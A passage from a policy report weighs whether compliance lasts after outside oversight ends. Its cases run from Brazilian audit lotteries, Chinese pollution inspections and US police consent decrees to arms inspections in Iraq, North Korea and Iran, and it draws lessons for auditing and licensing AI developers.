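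This explanation is plausible, but evidence from two places isn't enough to establish it. The Puerto Rican study compares audits with different timing, while the Brazilian one compares places with and without an earlier audit. The main penalty also seems to have been electoral in Puerto Rico and legal in Brazil.

The Brazilian model of how mayors learn helps to show what might happen if the lotteries stopped. A mayor begins with an estimate of the chance of an audit in any one term, written as a/(a + b), where a larger a + b means a firmer belief. After observing n more cases, y of which are audits, the mayor's estimate becomes

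(a + y) / (a + b + n)

An invented mayor with a = 2 and b = 8 starts with an estimate of 20%. An audit of his own town raises it to 3/11, or 27%. The government then quietly stops holding lotteries. The table shows how his estimate falls if he knows only about his own town, and if he also hears about nine neighbours.

| Terms since the lotteries stopped | Knows only about his own town | Also hears about nine neighbours |
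|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 27% |
| 1 | 25% | 14% |
| 2 | 23% | 10% |
| 4 | 20% | 6% |

In the earlier invented example, an AI developer kept running its safety test only while it believed the chance of detection was at least 20%. A mayor with the same threshold would comply for four terms if he knew only about audits in his own town, but would stop within one term if he also heard about other towns. Local media made the audits more effective while they lasted, but would also help mayors notice when the audits had ended.

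The Brazilian result is therefore good evidence that deterrence lasts between audits while the programme is running, but it doesn't show that mayors would have stayed honest without the programme.

### Inspections that seemed to improve safety for years

Workplace safety offers better evidence for the ordinary-practice view. From 1996 to 2006, California's safety regulator randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones the regulator had not selected. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 18%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%.

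Levine (2012) told a congressional subcommittee there was evidence that the decline in injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period the team had studied. The team counted injuries from insurance claims. Employers' own logs would have been misleading, because inspectors often make employers record injuries more fully, which can look like a rise in injuries.

The effect of an inspection may last five years for reasons other than fear or habit. An employer that fits a guard to a dangerous machine has no particular reason to remove it when the inspector leaves. Fewer injuries also save money. Levine estimates the saving at about $6,600 a year at these workplaces, where insurance costs averaged $25,253 a year. If an inspection shows an employer how to avoid costly accidents, the employer gains nothing by reverting, so the enforcement view would also predict lasting compliance.

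The size of the effect is also uncertain. The US Department of Labor's review of the study rates its causal evidence as moderate. The researchers did not know exactly which workplaces had been in the draw, so they built a comparison group by matching.

The same team later studied 13,251 workplaces in a federal programme that used a proper lottery to select workplaces for inspection. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, from Arnold Ventures, reports that serious injuries were 3% lower at the selected workplaces, averaged over the year of selection and the next three. This narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). About a fifth of the selected workplaces were not inspected in that time, and 24% of the others were inspected in the three years after the draw. Both would make the effect look smaller. Even so, a single inspection probably does less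 than the Californian figures suggest.

### What Chinese power plants did when the inspectors left

China's environmental inspections are a harder test, because the rule they enforced was expensive to follow. In 2016 and 2017, central government teams spent about a month in each mainland province and punished around 29,000 companies. Karplus and Wu (2020), in *Crackdowns in Hierarchies*, tracked air pollution around 973 coal power plants in 89 cities, using readings from the nearest monitoring station. Because the teams visited every province regardless of its record, and the government kept the schedule secret until shortly before each visit, cities still awaiting inspection are a reasonable comparison group.

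Sulphur dioxide near the plants was 25–27% lower while the inspectors were present, then rose again. Karplus and Wu say in one place that pollution returned to its earlier level within two to three months, and in another that this took 24 to 36 weeks. In a later version of the analysis, only somewhat more than half of the improvement disappeared.

The plants could change their conduct this fast because about 80% of them already had scrubbers, devices that remove sulphur dioxide from exhaust gases. Running a scrubber costs roughly a quarter of a generator's profit margin. Many plants appear to have run theirs during the inspections and stopped afterwards. Having already paid for the equipment did not keep them using it, because they saved money by switching it off. Plants generated somewhat less electricity during the inspections and more than usual for nearly six months afterwards, so some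 of the pollution was only postponed.

After the inspectors left, state-owned plants that answered to the provincial or national government reverted faster than those under city control. The city's environmental bureau remained, but it had little authority over a company that outranked it. This fits the view that domestic institutions determine whether improvements last, although even the city-controlled plants eventually went back to polluting.

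Pollution rose even though the central government could see air-quality readings throughout. Better monitoring might not have prevented this, because plant managers have little reason to worry about a reading if they think nobody will act on it. Karplus and Wu suggest that plant managers had come to think detection or punishment was less likely.

Shen, Wang and Zhang (2023) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance*, which examines pollution violations by industrial firms from 2014 to 2018. Before the inspections, firms that accounted for more of their city's industrial output committed more violations, presumably because local officials protected them. This pattern disappeared afterwards. The government had announced that inspections would recur, and Shen and colleagues argue that this threat restrained powerful firms between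 visits.

One example is Laoganma, which makes a popular sauce and is a large taxpayer in the city of Guiyang. The local government had signed a contract limiting environmental enforcement against the company. When inspectors arrived in April 2017, they received 19 complaints in three days about its greasy fumes. The company reportedly solved the problem by adopting new technology and relocating its factory. Relocating a factory is much harder to undo than switching on a scrubber.

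The two studies can both be right, since large firms may have lost their special protection even if plants in general went back to polluting more after the inspections. But the threat of another inspection seems to weaken with experience. In a 2023 thesis, *Local official and polluter accountability in China's environmental inspections*, Mengying Wu found that a repeat round of inspections had a smaller effect, as plants learned how serious the campaign was.

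Findings also differ on how much of the improvement lasted. Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?*, found a lasting reduction in sulphur dioxide and coarse particles across 285 cities, but they also describe a rebound in overall air pollution over roughly three years. They fitted a complicated curve to several years of data, so the plant-level study is the better guide to how quickly conduct changed.

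### When the need for permission ended overnight

The closest match to licensing comes from American elections. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required places with a history of racial discrimination, including nine whole states by 2013, to get federal approval before changing any voting rule. In June 2013, in *Shelby County v. Holder*, the Supreme Court struck down the formula that determined which places needed approval. The requirement ended almost everywhere at once, regardless of how well each place had behaved, so this case avoids the selection problem that arises when places earn their release through good conduct.

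In 2012, a federal court refused to approve Texas's strict voter identification law. The state announced that it would enforce the law on the same day in 2013 that the Supreme Court's ruling in Shelby County v. Holder freed it from needing federal approval. Texas had already passed the law and lacked only permission to enforce it, so no habit of compliance had to wear off first. A developer with a trained model awaiting approval would be in the same position if a government abolished AI licensing.

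Studies of the wider effects reach different results. *Voter Purges After Shelby* (Catalina Feder and Michael Miller, 2020) found that after the ruling, the rate at which officials removed names from the electoral roll rose by between 1.5 and 4.5 percentage points in places that had needed approval, relative to other places. *Voting Rights and the Resilience of Black Turnout* (Kyle Raze, 2022) found no significant fall in the relative turnout of Black voters.

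These results are compatible because one concerns what officials did and the other what voters did. Campaigners may have responded to the ruling by working harder to get people to the polls. Some of the removed names belonged to people who had died or moved away, so a higher removal rate doesn't prove discrimination. The removal rate is still the more relevant measure of reversion, since the law regulated officials' conduct.

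The ruling left in place a part of the Act that let voters sue over discriminatory rules after they took effect. Opponents of the Texas law did so and won changes to it in 2016, three years after the state began enforcing it. Lawsuits can partly replace prior approval, but the conduct continues in the meantime, and three years would cover several generations of AI models.

### How much of this applies to AI developers

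Many of an AI developer's safety measures, such as testing each new model and watching for misuse, cost money to keep running, as a scrubber does. If developers behave like the Chinese power plants, they will let these measures lapse sooner than ones they only have to build once.

An audit lottery for AI developers would need a different design from Brazil's. Brazil drew from thousands of municipalities, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and each would soon learn how often auditors visited the others. An auditor could instead visit every developer and choose at random what to check, as Brazil also did when it drew the projects to examine in each municipality. Suppose a developer makes 40 claims a year about its safety work and the auditor checks four. A single false claim has a 10% chance of being checked, but if five claims are false, there is a 43% chance that the auditor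 checks at least one. Random checks would therefore deter widespread cheating better than a single serious breach.

A single breach may matter more in AI than in corruption. A 7.9% fall in corrupt acts is valuable across a large country. But there are so few AI developers that an average is not very informative, and a policy that kept all but one of them compliant could still fail if that one released a dangerous model.

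Repeated dealings could help an overseer. Brazilian mayors can serve only two consecutive terms, but a developer may face the same regulator for much longer, so the regulator can learn where to look and remember past breaches. However, the Puerto Rican mayors suggest that a developer that passes an audit may gain enough trust from customers and officials to take more risks before the next one.

As with the Chinese plants that outranked their city's regulator, a US state may struggle to enforce its AI law against a company that the federal government considers vital to national security, even if the state's inspectors never leave.

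The lasting improvement in Californian workplaces is the result least likely to carry over to catastrophic risks. Employers and their insurers would have paid for many of the injuries that were prevented. If somebody used a developer's model to make a biological weapon, the developer would bear only a small part of the harm, but it would keep most of the profit from an early release. The comparison is better for ordinary faults, such as a model leaking customers' data, because the developer loses business over them whether or not anyone inspects it.

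## Whether local bodies keep reforms going after monitors and international commissions leave

When China's inspection teams left, each city still had an environmental bureau, but the bureau could do little about power plants that outranked it. Cases where local bodies had more power than these bureaus help test the view that domestic institutions decide what lasts. American police departments are the best-documented examples, because the federal government has put dozens of them under outside supervision and later released some. In two other examples, Guatemala's anti-corruption prosecutors and Bangladesh's garment factories, the departing overseer was international. None of this evidence concerns AI developers.

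### How a consent decree begins and ends

A consent decree is a court order whose terms both sides of a lawsuit have accepted. In policing, the process usually starts with the US Justice Department, which since 1994 has had the power to sue a police department over a "pattern or practice" of unlawful conduct. Rushin calculates in *Structural Reform Litigation in American Police Departments* (2015) that by 2015 the Justice Department had used this power to investigate agencies serving nearly one in five Americans.

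Most cities settle by agreeing to a consent decree. Barge, Friedman and McGough explain in *Monitoring Law Enforcement Consent Decrees* that the decree lists the changes a city must make in areas such as training, supervision and discipline, and that a judge can hold the city in contempt if it doesn't make them. Almost every decree also provides for a monitor, an outside team that checks progress for the judge and helps the department comply. The decree can end once the department has shown, usually over a set period, that it follows the new rules in practice.

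Police departments therefore earn their release from oversight. Because of the selection effect described at the start, any department that reverts afterward is a bad sign for imposed oversight in general.

### What happened in Pittsburgh, Washington and Cincinnati

*Examining the Sustainability of Pattern or Practice Police Misconduct Reform* (Chanin, 2015) followed three police departments for several years after their release. Pittsburgh had a consent decree, while Washington and Cincinnati had similar settlements called memoranda of agreement. To be released, a department typically had to be 95% compliant for at least two years. The table gives the main results.

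| City | Federal oversight | Allegations of misconduct | Use of force by officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 1997–2002 | Yearly average rose from 556 under the decree to 822 in the six years after it | Yearly average rose from 1,033 in 2003–2005 to 1,427 in 2006–2012 |
| Washington | 2001–2008 | Rose from 771 in 2007 to 1,259 in 2009 | Rose 162% between 2005 and 2007, then fell in 2008 and 2009 |
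| Cincinnati | 2002–2007 | Allegations of excessive force fell 36% between 2006 and 2012 | Fell 46% between 2002 and 2012 |

Pittsburgh's police reforms at first seemed to last. Researchers from the Vera Institute of Justice visited between March 2003 and March 2004 and concluded that the main changes had outlasted the decree. The department still used its new training and its system for spotting problem officers. But the reforming chief, Robert McNeilly, was still in charge, and the city office that investigated complaints was still under the decree. The officers surveyed resented the process, and very few thought it had improved their work.

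McNeilly left in January 2006 after a new mayor took office. He offered to stay temporarily to help his successor, but the mayor turned him down. In 2010 the city's independent review board was trying to investigate how police had treated protesters at a summit the year before. A later mayor, Luke Ravenstahl, went to court to keep documents from the board and replaced five of its seven members. By 2014 another mayor was saying the department was close to needing a second consent decree.

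The figures don't show that McNeilly's departure caused the decline. Allegations had been rising since 1998, while the monitor was still there. The available counts of force start only after the decree, so they compare McNeilly's last years with his successors' time in the job. More crime can't explain the increase, because crime fell. Complaints can also rise because residents have come to trust the process, but that is less likely here because internal discipline became less frequent over the same years.

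Whether the reforms lasted in Washington depends on the measure. Allegations jumped when oversight ended, while payouts in lawsuits over police force continued to fall, excluding those from two mass protests. Reported use of force and complaints both rose in the last years of monitoring, but in the year the monitor left, reported force fell while complaints kept rising. The monitor's final report called the reforms "embedded" in the department's policies and practices. But police arrested more than 90 of the department's officers between 2009 and 2012, despite its system meant to identify troubled officers early.

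Part of the problem is that monitors mostly check procedures. For instance, Washington's monitor measured what share of the required use-of-force reports officers had completed. A department can complete nearly all of its reports while the number of incidents more than doubles. Chanin wants monitors to set targets for outcomes as well. Similarly, an AI developer could run every test on an auditor's list while its models become easier to misuse in ways the list doesn't cover.

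### Why Cincinnati was different

Cincinnati's reform began after a police officer shot an unarmed Black teenager in April 2001 and riots followed. Besides its agreement with the Justice Department, the city signed a private settlement, now known as the Collaborative Agreement, with community groups and the local police union. The city had to change how its police fought crime and dealt with residents, as well as how they used force. It also created the Citizen Complaint Authority to investigate complaints.

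The 46% fall in the use of force covers the monitored years as well as the years after them, so it overstates the decline after oversight ended. Complaints are better evidence because the comparison starts in 2006, the last full year of federal oversight. The authority investigated about 88 allegations of excessive force that year and 56 in 2012, even though the reforms had made complaining easier. Residents once had to complain in person at a police station, but they could now phone, email or stay anonymous.

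Chanin doesn't say which feature of Cincinnati's reform made the difference, but he suggests studying several further, including support from city leaders, the strength of the complaints authority and efforts to win over the union. The Collaborative Agreement may have mattered most, because it gave residents and officers their own stake in a bargain that didn't include the Justice Department, and they were still there after the federal lawyers left.

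In July 2026, Cincinnati city leaders, police officials and community advocates met to recommit to the city's Collaborative Agreement, as Shakur (2026) reports in *Cincinnati leaders recommit to Collaborative Agreement reforms, address racial disparities in policing*. Racial disparities had persisted, so the agreement has not solved everything it was meant to. Still, it has lasted more than two decades, which is unusual and seems to owe more to people repeatedly renewing their commitment than to habit.

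### How much three cities can prove

Between 1994 and 2008 the Justice Department pursued formal police reform in 24 places. Eleven met the conditions for release, but only three of those were willing or able to give Chanin data. Cincinnati was the one clear success among the three, so the total among the 11 could be anywhere from one to nine, depending on how many of the other eight kept their reforms. Departments with something to hide may have been less willing to share records, but some may not have kept the records at all.

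Chanin draws no causal conclusions. In many cases he had no figures from before the reform, and Washington had changed how it counted force. Cincinnati also differed from Pittsburgh in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of its complaints authority.

Other evidence is broadly consistent with his findings but not strong. *When Oversight Ends*, a student article in NU Political Review, summarises a study of 23 places under consent decrees in which civil rights lawsuits against the police declined modestly and gradually. In some places the decline stopped after oversight ended. The article also describes research by Li Sian Goh that found no significant change in police killings after a decree unless the court had also appointed a monitor. This suggests that monitoring matters more than the decree's text, at least while the decree is in force. Chanin cites a similar case from Arizona's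 juvenile prisons, which were under federal control from 2004 to 2007. Suicide prevention and education worsened after the overseers left.

### Letting the monitor leave gradually

Chanin thinks reforms fade partly because of how federal oversight ends. When the Justice Department declares a police department reformed and turns to other work, officers who never liked the changes may conclude that nobody needs to think about them any more. He recommends that outsiders check on the department periodically after the agreement ends. In Los Angeles, a 2009 transition agreement let the court keep its authority over the remaining problems until the judge was satisfied.

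New Orleans planned a more detailed handover. Under a plan that took effect in January 2025, its police department would audit itself for two years while the consent decree monitor carried out spot audits. *Monitor's First Quarterly Report of the Sustainment Period* (2025) describes a spot audit as a limited review of an audit the department has already done. The monitor thus moves from checking officers to checking the department's auditors, who will check the officers after the monitor leaves.

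This seems a sensible way to find out whether a local body is ready, though it tests skill better than willingness. The department's auditors know that the monitor may check their work, so a good result doesn't show that they would report bad news to a chief who didn't want to hear it. Occasional outside checks, continued for years after the monitor's main work ends, could distinguish willingness from skill. Chanin proposes something close to this.

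### Minneapolis and Louisville after the Justice Department dropped its cases

In May 2025 the Justice Department announced that it would drop its cases against Minneapolis and Louisville. Both cities had agreed to federal consent decrees in the last weeks of the Biden administration, but judges had not yet approved them, so federal oversight had not begun. The two cities therefore show what a city does when the pressure that led to its promises disappears, rather than whether established federal oversight lasts.

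Minneapolis already had a separate agreement with its state government. Louisville had none, so on the day of the federal announcement its mayor, Craig Greenberg, presented a plan called the Community Commitment, with many of the same reforms. The same firm, Effective Law Enforcement for All, became the monitor in both cities, but under very different terms.

| | Minneapolis | Louisville |
|---|---|---|
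| Basis of the reforms | Agreement with the state human rights department, which a state court enforces | The mayor's own plan |
| Who can end them | Only the court | The city |
| What the monitor does | Reviews and approves policies and training, and reports on progress | Reports to a commission of residents and others |
| Latest position | Behind schedule in June 2026 | One of 13 policy areas complete in November 2026 |

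The legal difference matters most if a mayor loses interest. The Minnesota Department of Human Rights says that only the court can end the state agreement, after full and sustained compliance. In Louisville, the judge permanently dismissed the federal case at the end of 2025, and Louisville Public Media's *Judge tosses out federal police reform plan for Louisville* (2026) notes that no future president can revive it. The dismissal removes most of the deterrent effect of an overseer who might return, although new misconduct could presumably lead to a new case.

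Police reform in Minneapolis has legal force but has still been slow. In May 2025 the monitor praised the city for making more progress in its first year than almost any other city. A year later the state's human rights commissioner, Rebecca Lucero, told MPR News that she was "not comfortable" with its progress (*'I'm not comfortable with where things are'*, 2026). The monitor's June 2026 report praised the training on use of force but criticised delays and a backlog of internal investigations, according to CBS News' *Latest Minneapolis police reform report praises training policies, accountability* (2026). Part of the delay came from a federal immigration operation that diverted police resources for about 12 weeks, which the monitor called a severe disruption in a passage quoted by the Miami Herald (2026).

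MPR News' *Minneapolis misused police coaching* (2026) reports that the monitor also found Minneapolis police had often wrongly sent discipline cases to "coaching", or one-to-one training. In a city review of chiefs' decisions between January 2024 and May 2026, coaching was the most common response to proven misconduct, at about 45% of outcomes. FOX 9's *Minneapolis police coaching is common response to misconduct allegations, report shows* explains that the public can't see those decisions because coaching does not count as discipline. If the monitor left, residents could not easily find out whether the misuse had stopped.

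Louisville's results are mixed. By mid-2026 the city had expanded a program that sends mental health specialists instead of police to some emergency calls. But a panel on the police department's handling of mental health first met in March 2026, almost a year after the city announced it, according to ProPublica's *After the Trump DOJ Halted Police Reform, This City Stepped In*. That month officers killed Katelyn Hall, a 28-year-old woman in a mental health crisis. The police chief replied that the department had answered 3,200 mental health calls the previous year and that about eight had led to injury.

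The most recent account, *Louisville's Police Reform Plan Lags* (2026), comes from The Louisville Focal, a local site of uncertain reliability. In it, the monitor's lead in the city says that only the use-of-force policies are complete and that the police have not yet sent new drafts in nine of the 13 areas. The article also reports that the Metro Council, the city's legislature, has not passed the plan. The monitor's lead called such delays common in a first year, and the slow pace in Minneapolis supports her claim. It is too early to tell whether Louisville's reform is failing or just slow.

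Reviews of police records also leave open whether reforms last after federal oversight ends. ProPublica describes nearly 50 uses of force in Louisville between December 2024 and April 2025, and in more than half of them it found practices that federal investigators had criticised in 2023. The American Civil Liberties Union found similar problems in Minneapolis records from around the same time. Both sets of records predate the federal withdrawal, so they provide a baseline for judging later conduct but cannot show whether the police reverted to old practices afterwards.

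### Guatemala's prosecutors after the UN-backed commission

The International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala (CICIG) began work in 2007 under an agreement between the government and the United Nations. Its task was to help investigate criminal networks inside the state. It had foreign investigators and money from foreign governments, but it could not prosecute anyone on its own. It worked through a special unit, later called FECI, in the public prosecutor's office, whose staff it helped train.

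In 2015 the international commission in Guatemala and local prosecutors exposed a customs fraud that led to the resignation of President Otto Pérez Molina, whom a court later convicted. Jimmy Morales, who became president in January 2016, at first supported the commission but turned against it when it began to investigate his relatives and his campaign's finances. In 2018 he announced that he would not renew its mandate. He tried to expel it in January 2019, but the Constitutional Court blocked him, and the commission continued until its mandate expired that September.

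FECI kept roughly its old form for almost two years after the commission left. In July 2021, Attorney General Consuelo Porras dismissed its head, Juan Francisco Sandoval, who left the country within hours. Under new leadership the unit prosecuted people who had worked on the earlier corruption cases. One of them, the former FECI prosecutor Virginia Laparra, spent nearly two years in prison, and dozens of other prosecutors and judges went into exile. In 2023 the unit tried to suspend the party of Bernardo Arévalo, an anti-corruption candidate who later won the presidency.

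Guatemala therefore kept a standing domestic institution with legal authority and a budget, but it did more harm to the original reform than an empty office would have, because the people who controlled it no longer wanted the rule it was there to apply. A 2016 reform meant to shield prosecutors from political pressure had made this harder to reverse. It let a president remove the attorney general only after a final criminal conviction, so when Arévalo took office in January 2024, he couldn't dismiss Porras. As with President Duda's use of the Polish tribunal, a protection designed for one set of officials ended up protecting their opponents.

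### Bangladesh's factory inspections under a council that includes the industry

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, international clothing brands and two global union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and independent engineers inspected around 1,600 factories. The brands had to stop buying from any factory that refused to make repairs, so the oversight was imposed on factory owners, though not by a government.

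Factory owners and the Bangladeshi government wanted the Accord to leave. After a long court case, the Accord and the owners' association agreed on a handover, and in June 2020 a new body, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over the Accord's inspectors and offices in Bangladesh. Brands, unions and factory owners each hold a third of the seats on the council's board, whereas under the Accord the owners had no vote on how inspectors did their work.

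By October 2014 the Accord's engineers had found more than 80,000 hazards in about 1,100 factories. By the handover, factories had repaired more than 90% of the hazards found in the first inspections. That is a much better record than most overseers leave, and many of the repairs, such as stronger columns and fire doors, are hard to undo.

The repair rate is less useful for judging the council. Suppose factories had fixed 90,000 of 100,000 hazards by the handover. A council that did nothing would still report a rate of 90%. If it added new factories with many unrepaired hazards, its rate would fall even if it inspected them well. The rate also counts a lock on an exit door the same as a missing fire alarm system, although the alarm costs far more and is likely to be among the last repairs. A better comparison would use the same definitions before and after June 2020 to measure the number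 of unannounced inspections, the time taken to resolve workers' complaints and the number of factories that lost their customers for refusing repairs.

Brands also remained legally bound after the handover. In September 2021 they and the unions signed a successor agreement, the International Accord, which relies on the council for inspections in Bangladesh. The inspectors changed employer, but a brand that ignores its duties under the agreement can still face a legal claim. Bangladesh is therefore a poor test of what a local body can do alone, but a fairly hopeful example of transferring the daily work while keeping outside enforcement.

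### What separated the cases

Legal authority mattered mainly as a way to stop someone from ending the reform. Louisville's first inspector general, Ed Harness, told ProPublica that the city's plan has "no enforceability by law". In Cleveland, the city and the Justice Department jointly asked a judge in February 2026 to end an almost 11-year-old decree. The monitor had not yet found substantial compliance in seven sections of it, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Monitor* (2026). When both the overseer and the body it oversees want to end oversight, the judge may be the only one left who can keep it in place.

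Control of appointments mattered more in Pittsburgh and Guatemala. In both places, the body meant to continue the reform stayed open, but a political leader changed who ran it. Staggered terms would slow such a change on a board. If one seat on a seven-member board opened each year and nobody could dismiss a member early, a hostile mayor would need four years to appoint a majority, which is a full term in many cities. Staggering does not help when one person runs the institution, as in the Guatemalan prosecutor's office or a police department. Chicago faced this problem in October 2026, when its police superintendent announced his retirement with the department in full compliance with 32% of its consent decree. The lead monitor called it a test of whether the reforms were "built into how it operates", according to WTTW News' *CPD Now in Full Compliance With 32% of Consent Decree* (2026).

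Money affects both monitoring and the willingness to accept it. WDRB reports that Louisville's monitor works under a renewable contract of up to five years with the city government. The city can therefore stop paying if it dislikes the findings. Guatemala's commission did not depend on the government it investigated, but its foreign funding ended when it left. The Accord charged the brands fees, but the brands were bound by contract and could not easily cut off the inspectors. Reform can also pay for itself. An official in Detroit told Rushin that savings on lawsuits had covered the cost of monitoring two or three times over. A city that saves money this way has a reason to continue, like the Californian employers who saved on insurance after an inspection.

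In Cincinnati and Bangladesh, the two most encouraging cases, organised groups were parties to the agreement and could act when others broke it. In 2016 the garment unions took two brands to arbitration in The Hague for failing to get their suppliers to complete repairs. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million. Unions can also punish a breach by striking, without help from a court. Guatemalans protested in large numbers in 2015, and opponents of Morales won in the Constitutional Court while its judges were sympathetic. But they had no contract with the attorney general and no practical way to stop her from dismissing a prosecutor.

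American law makes it hard for ordinary residents to keep police reforms going through the courts. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that a man whom Los Angeles police had choked could not obtain an order against chokeholds, because he could not show that they were likely to choke him again. He could still seek damages for the choking. Similarly, someone harmed by an AI model might be able to claim compensation but not to make the developer test its next model. A customer or insurer whose contract required the test would have a stronger claim, but might choose not to enforce it.

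## What states have done after arms inspectors left

A judge can order Minneapolis to catch up when it falls behind on police reform. No comparable court can enforce arms inspections, because a state can refuse inspectors entry and accept the consequences. Inspectors of AI training would be in the same position if they were overseeing a state, so arms inspections are the closest evidence on what could last after such monitoring ends. None of that evidence concerns AI, and governments that expel inspectors are unlikely to be typical of those that admit them.

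### Iraq rebuilt no stockpiles but broke its missile limit

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and any missile with a range above 150 km. A special commission, UNSCOM, checked Iraq's compliance together with the IAEA. On 31 October 1998 Iraq halted all of UNSCOM's work, according to a UN chronology, and four days later UNSCOM told the Council that it could give no assurance that Iraq was complying.

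Iraq let the inspectors return in mid-November, but they stayed only a month. On 15 December the IAEA reported that Iraq had cooperated enough for it to do its work, while UNSCOM reported continued obstruction. The Arms Control Association notes that the United States and Britain had ordered an attack two days earlier because they expected a negative report. UNSCOM withdrew its staff before the bombing began, and the Council on Foreign Relations records that they never returned. Iraq, the United States and Britain therefore share responsibility for ending the inspections.

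After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country for banned weapons. Its 2004 report, *Regime Strategic Intent*, concluded that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme and destroyed his undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and had abandoned the biological programme by about 1996. The group found no sign that he restarted any of these programmes during the four years without inspectors.

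The Iraq Survey Group judged that Saddam Hussein meant to resume chemical weapons work once the UN lifted its sanctions. It concluded that ending the sanctions was his first priority, and that the discovery of a banned programme would have ruined his chances. He may also have feared an attack. His restraint looks like residual deterrence, although it depended on sanctions that stayed in place after the inspectors left.

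But the sanctions were weakening. From late 1996 a UN programme let Iraq sell oil to pay for food. The government made more than $11 billion by abusing the programme, smuggling and making illicit trade deals. By the end of 1999 Iraq was close to escaping the sanctions in practice. Nobody knows how long its restraint would have lasted if it had not been invaded.

Iraq's missile programme was the exception. The UN allowed Iraq to have missiles with a range of up to 150 km, so it had kept its missile engineers employed and most of its factories intact. Work sped up after the inspectors left, and the government authorised designs that would have broken the limit, some with a range of up to 1,000 km. None of the long-range designs reached production, but Iraq began work on a shorter-range missile, the Al Samud II, in 2001, and the army had it by 2002. UN inspectors returned that November, and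 in February 2003 the UN banned the missile and ordered Iraq to destroy it.

Iraq thus broke the rule in the area where it had been allowed to keep working just below the limit. It also kept a chemical industry that could probably have made large quantities of mustard gas within three to six months. UN monitoring had led Iraq to set up a national system for tracking chemical equipment with both civilian and military uses. The Survey Group thought this system would also have helped the government move the equipment quickly into weapons work.

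The evidence about Saddam's motives is weaker than the evidence about the stockpiles. Much of it comes from interviews with detained officials, who had good reason to avoid incriminating themselves.

### How the loss of inspectors led to a false alarm

US intelligence badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 and overestimated it after 1998. A US presidential commission's *Case Study* (2005) reconstructs the second mistake. In 1999 analysts noted that Iraq now had more opportunity for secret work, but they had no specific evidence of any. At the end of 2000 they still saw no major steps towards rebuilding the programme.

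In March 2001 US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which had more nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely for rockets. In October 2002 most of the agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and they estimated its chemical weapons stockpile at up to 500 tonnes. Both judgements were wrong, and the tubes were almost certainly for rockets.

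The commission considered the original suspicion reasonable but found that it had "hardened into a presumption". Some analysts came to treat a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding things well. This was a mistake. Suppose outsiders think there is a 50% chance that a state has a banned programme. If inspectors would find such a programme 80% of the time, a year in which they find nothing should lower the estimate to 17%. If satellites and spies would find it only 20% of the time, the estimate should fall to 44%. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence without inspectors, but it should never make outsiders more suspicious.

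Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Issues for the US Intelligence Community*, found that US intelligence analysis of Iraq relied heavily on information from before late 1998. PBS (2004) reported that a Senate committee had concluded that the CIA had no human sources in Iraq after the inspectors left. According to the Arms Control Association's *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES*, the agencies had "relied too heavily on UN inspectors" while the inspectors were there. Good inspections can therefore make a later withdrawal more damaging if governments see no need for a second source of information.

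Inspectors corrected part of the error soon after they returned. The IAEA concluded, as the Department of Energy had, that the tubes were probably for rockets. The United States still invaded in March 2003, and faulty intelligence was not its only reason.

### North Korea already had the material for a bomb

Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze a reactor and a plutonium extraction plant at Yongbyon. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze, and about 8,000 used fuel rods stayed in sealed storage. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after Washington accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment and the fuel oil shipments promised under the deal stopped.

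In December 2002 North Korea removed the seals and cameras and ordered the inspectors out. On 10 January 2003 it announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It restarted the reactor within weeks, and by the end of the year it said it had extracted the plutonium from the rods. It tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006, less than four years after expelling the inspectors.

Outsiders learned much of this because North Korea wanted them to. In January 2004 it showed the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker that the storage pond was empty. It announced the 2006 test several days in advance, and seismic stations around the world recorded the explosion.

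Inspectors came back in 2007 under a new deal, and North Korea expelled them again in April 2009. This time it tested a nuclear device less than six weeks later. It could test so soon because the inspectors had monitored the Yongbyon site but had never controlled North Korea's weapons or the plutonium it had already extracted.

North Korea then filled a building at Yongbyon with centrifuges. Satellites could photograph the roof, but outsiders couldn't confirm what was inside until North Korea invited Hecker to see it in November 2010. Expelling the inspectors had also brought few consequences at first. The Security Council took no action against North Korea in 2003 and imposed broad sanctions only after the 2006 nuclear test.

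### Iran broke its limits while inspectors watched

Iran exceeded limits on its nuclear program while inspectors were still in place, after it had lost a reason to comply. A 2015 agreement limited Iran to enriching uranium to 3.67%, enough for power stations, in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, but the IAEA's inspectors stayed. Iran kept within the main limits for about a year and then exceeded them in steps.

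| Date | Highest level of enrichment | What inspectors could see |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Within the 3.67% limit | Everything the deal provided for |
| July 2019 | About 4.5% | Everything the deal provided for |
| January 2021 | 20% | Everything the deal provided for |
| February 2021 | 20% | Declared nuclear sites, but no new camera recordings and no short-notice visits elsewhere |
| April 2021 | 60% | As in February 2021 |
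| June 2022 | 60% | Declared nuclear sites, after Iran removed 27 cameras |
| June 2025 | 60% | Nothing at the bombed sites after the Israeli and US strikes |
| November 2026 | Unknown | In recent months, only the Bushehr power station |

Before the deal, Iran had enriched uranium to no more than 20%. It later went beyond that level and reached 60%. Weapons need uranium enriched to about 90%, but most of the enrichment work is done by 60%.

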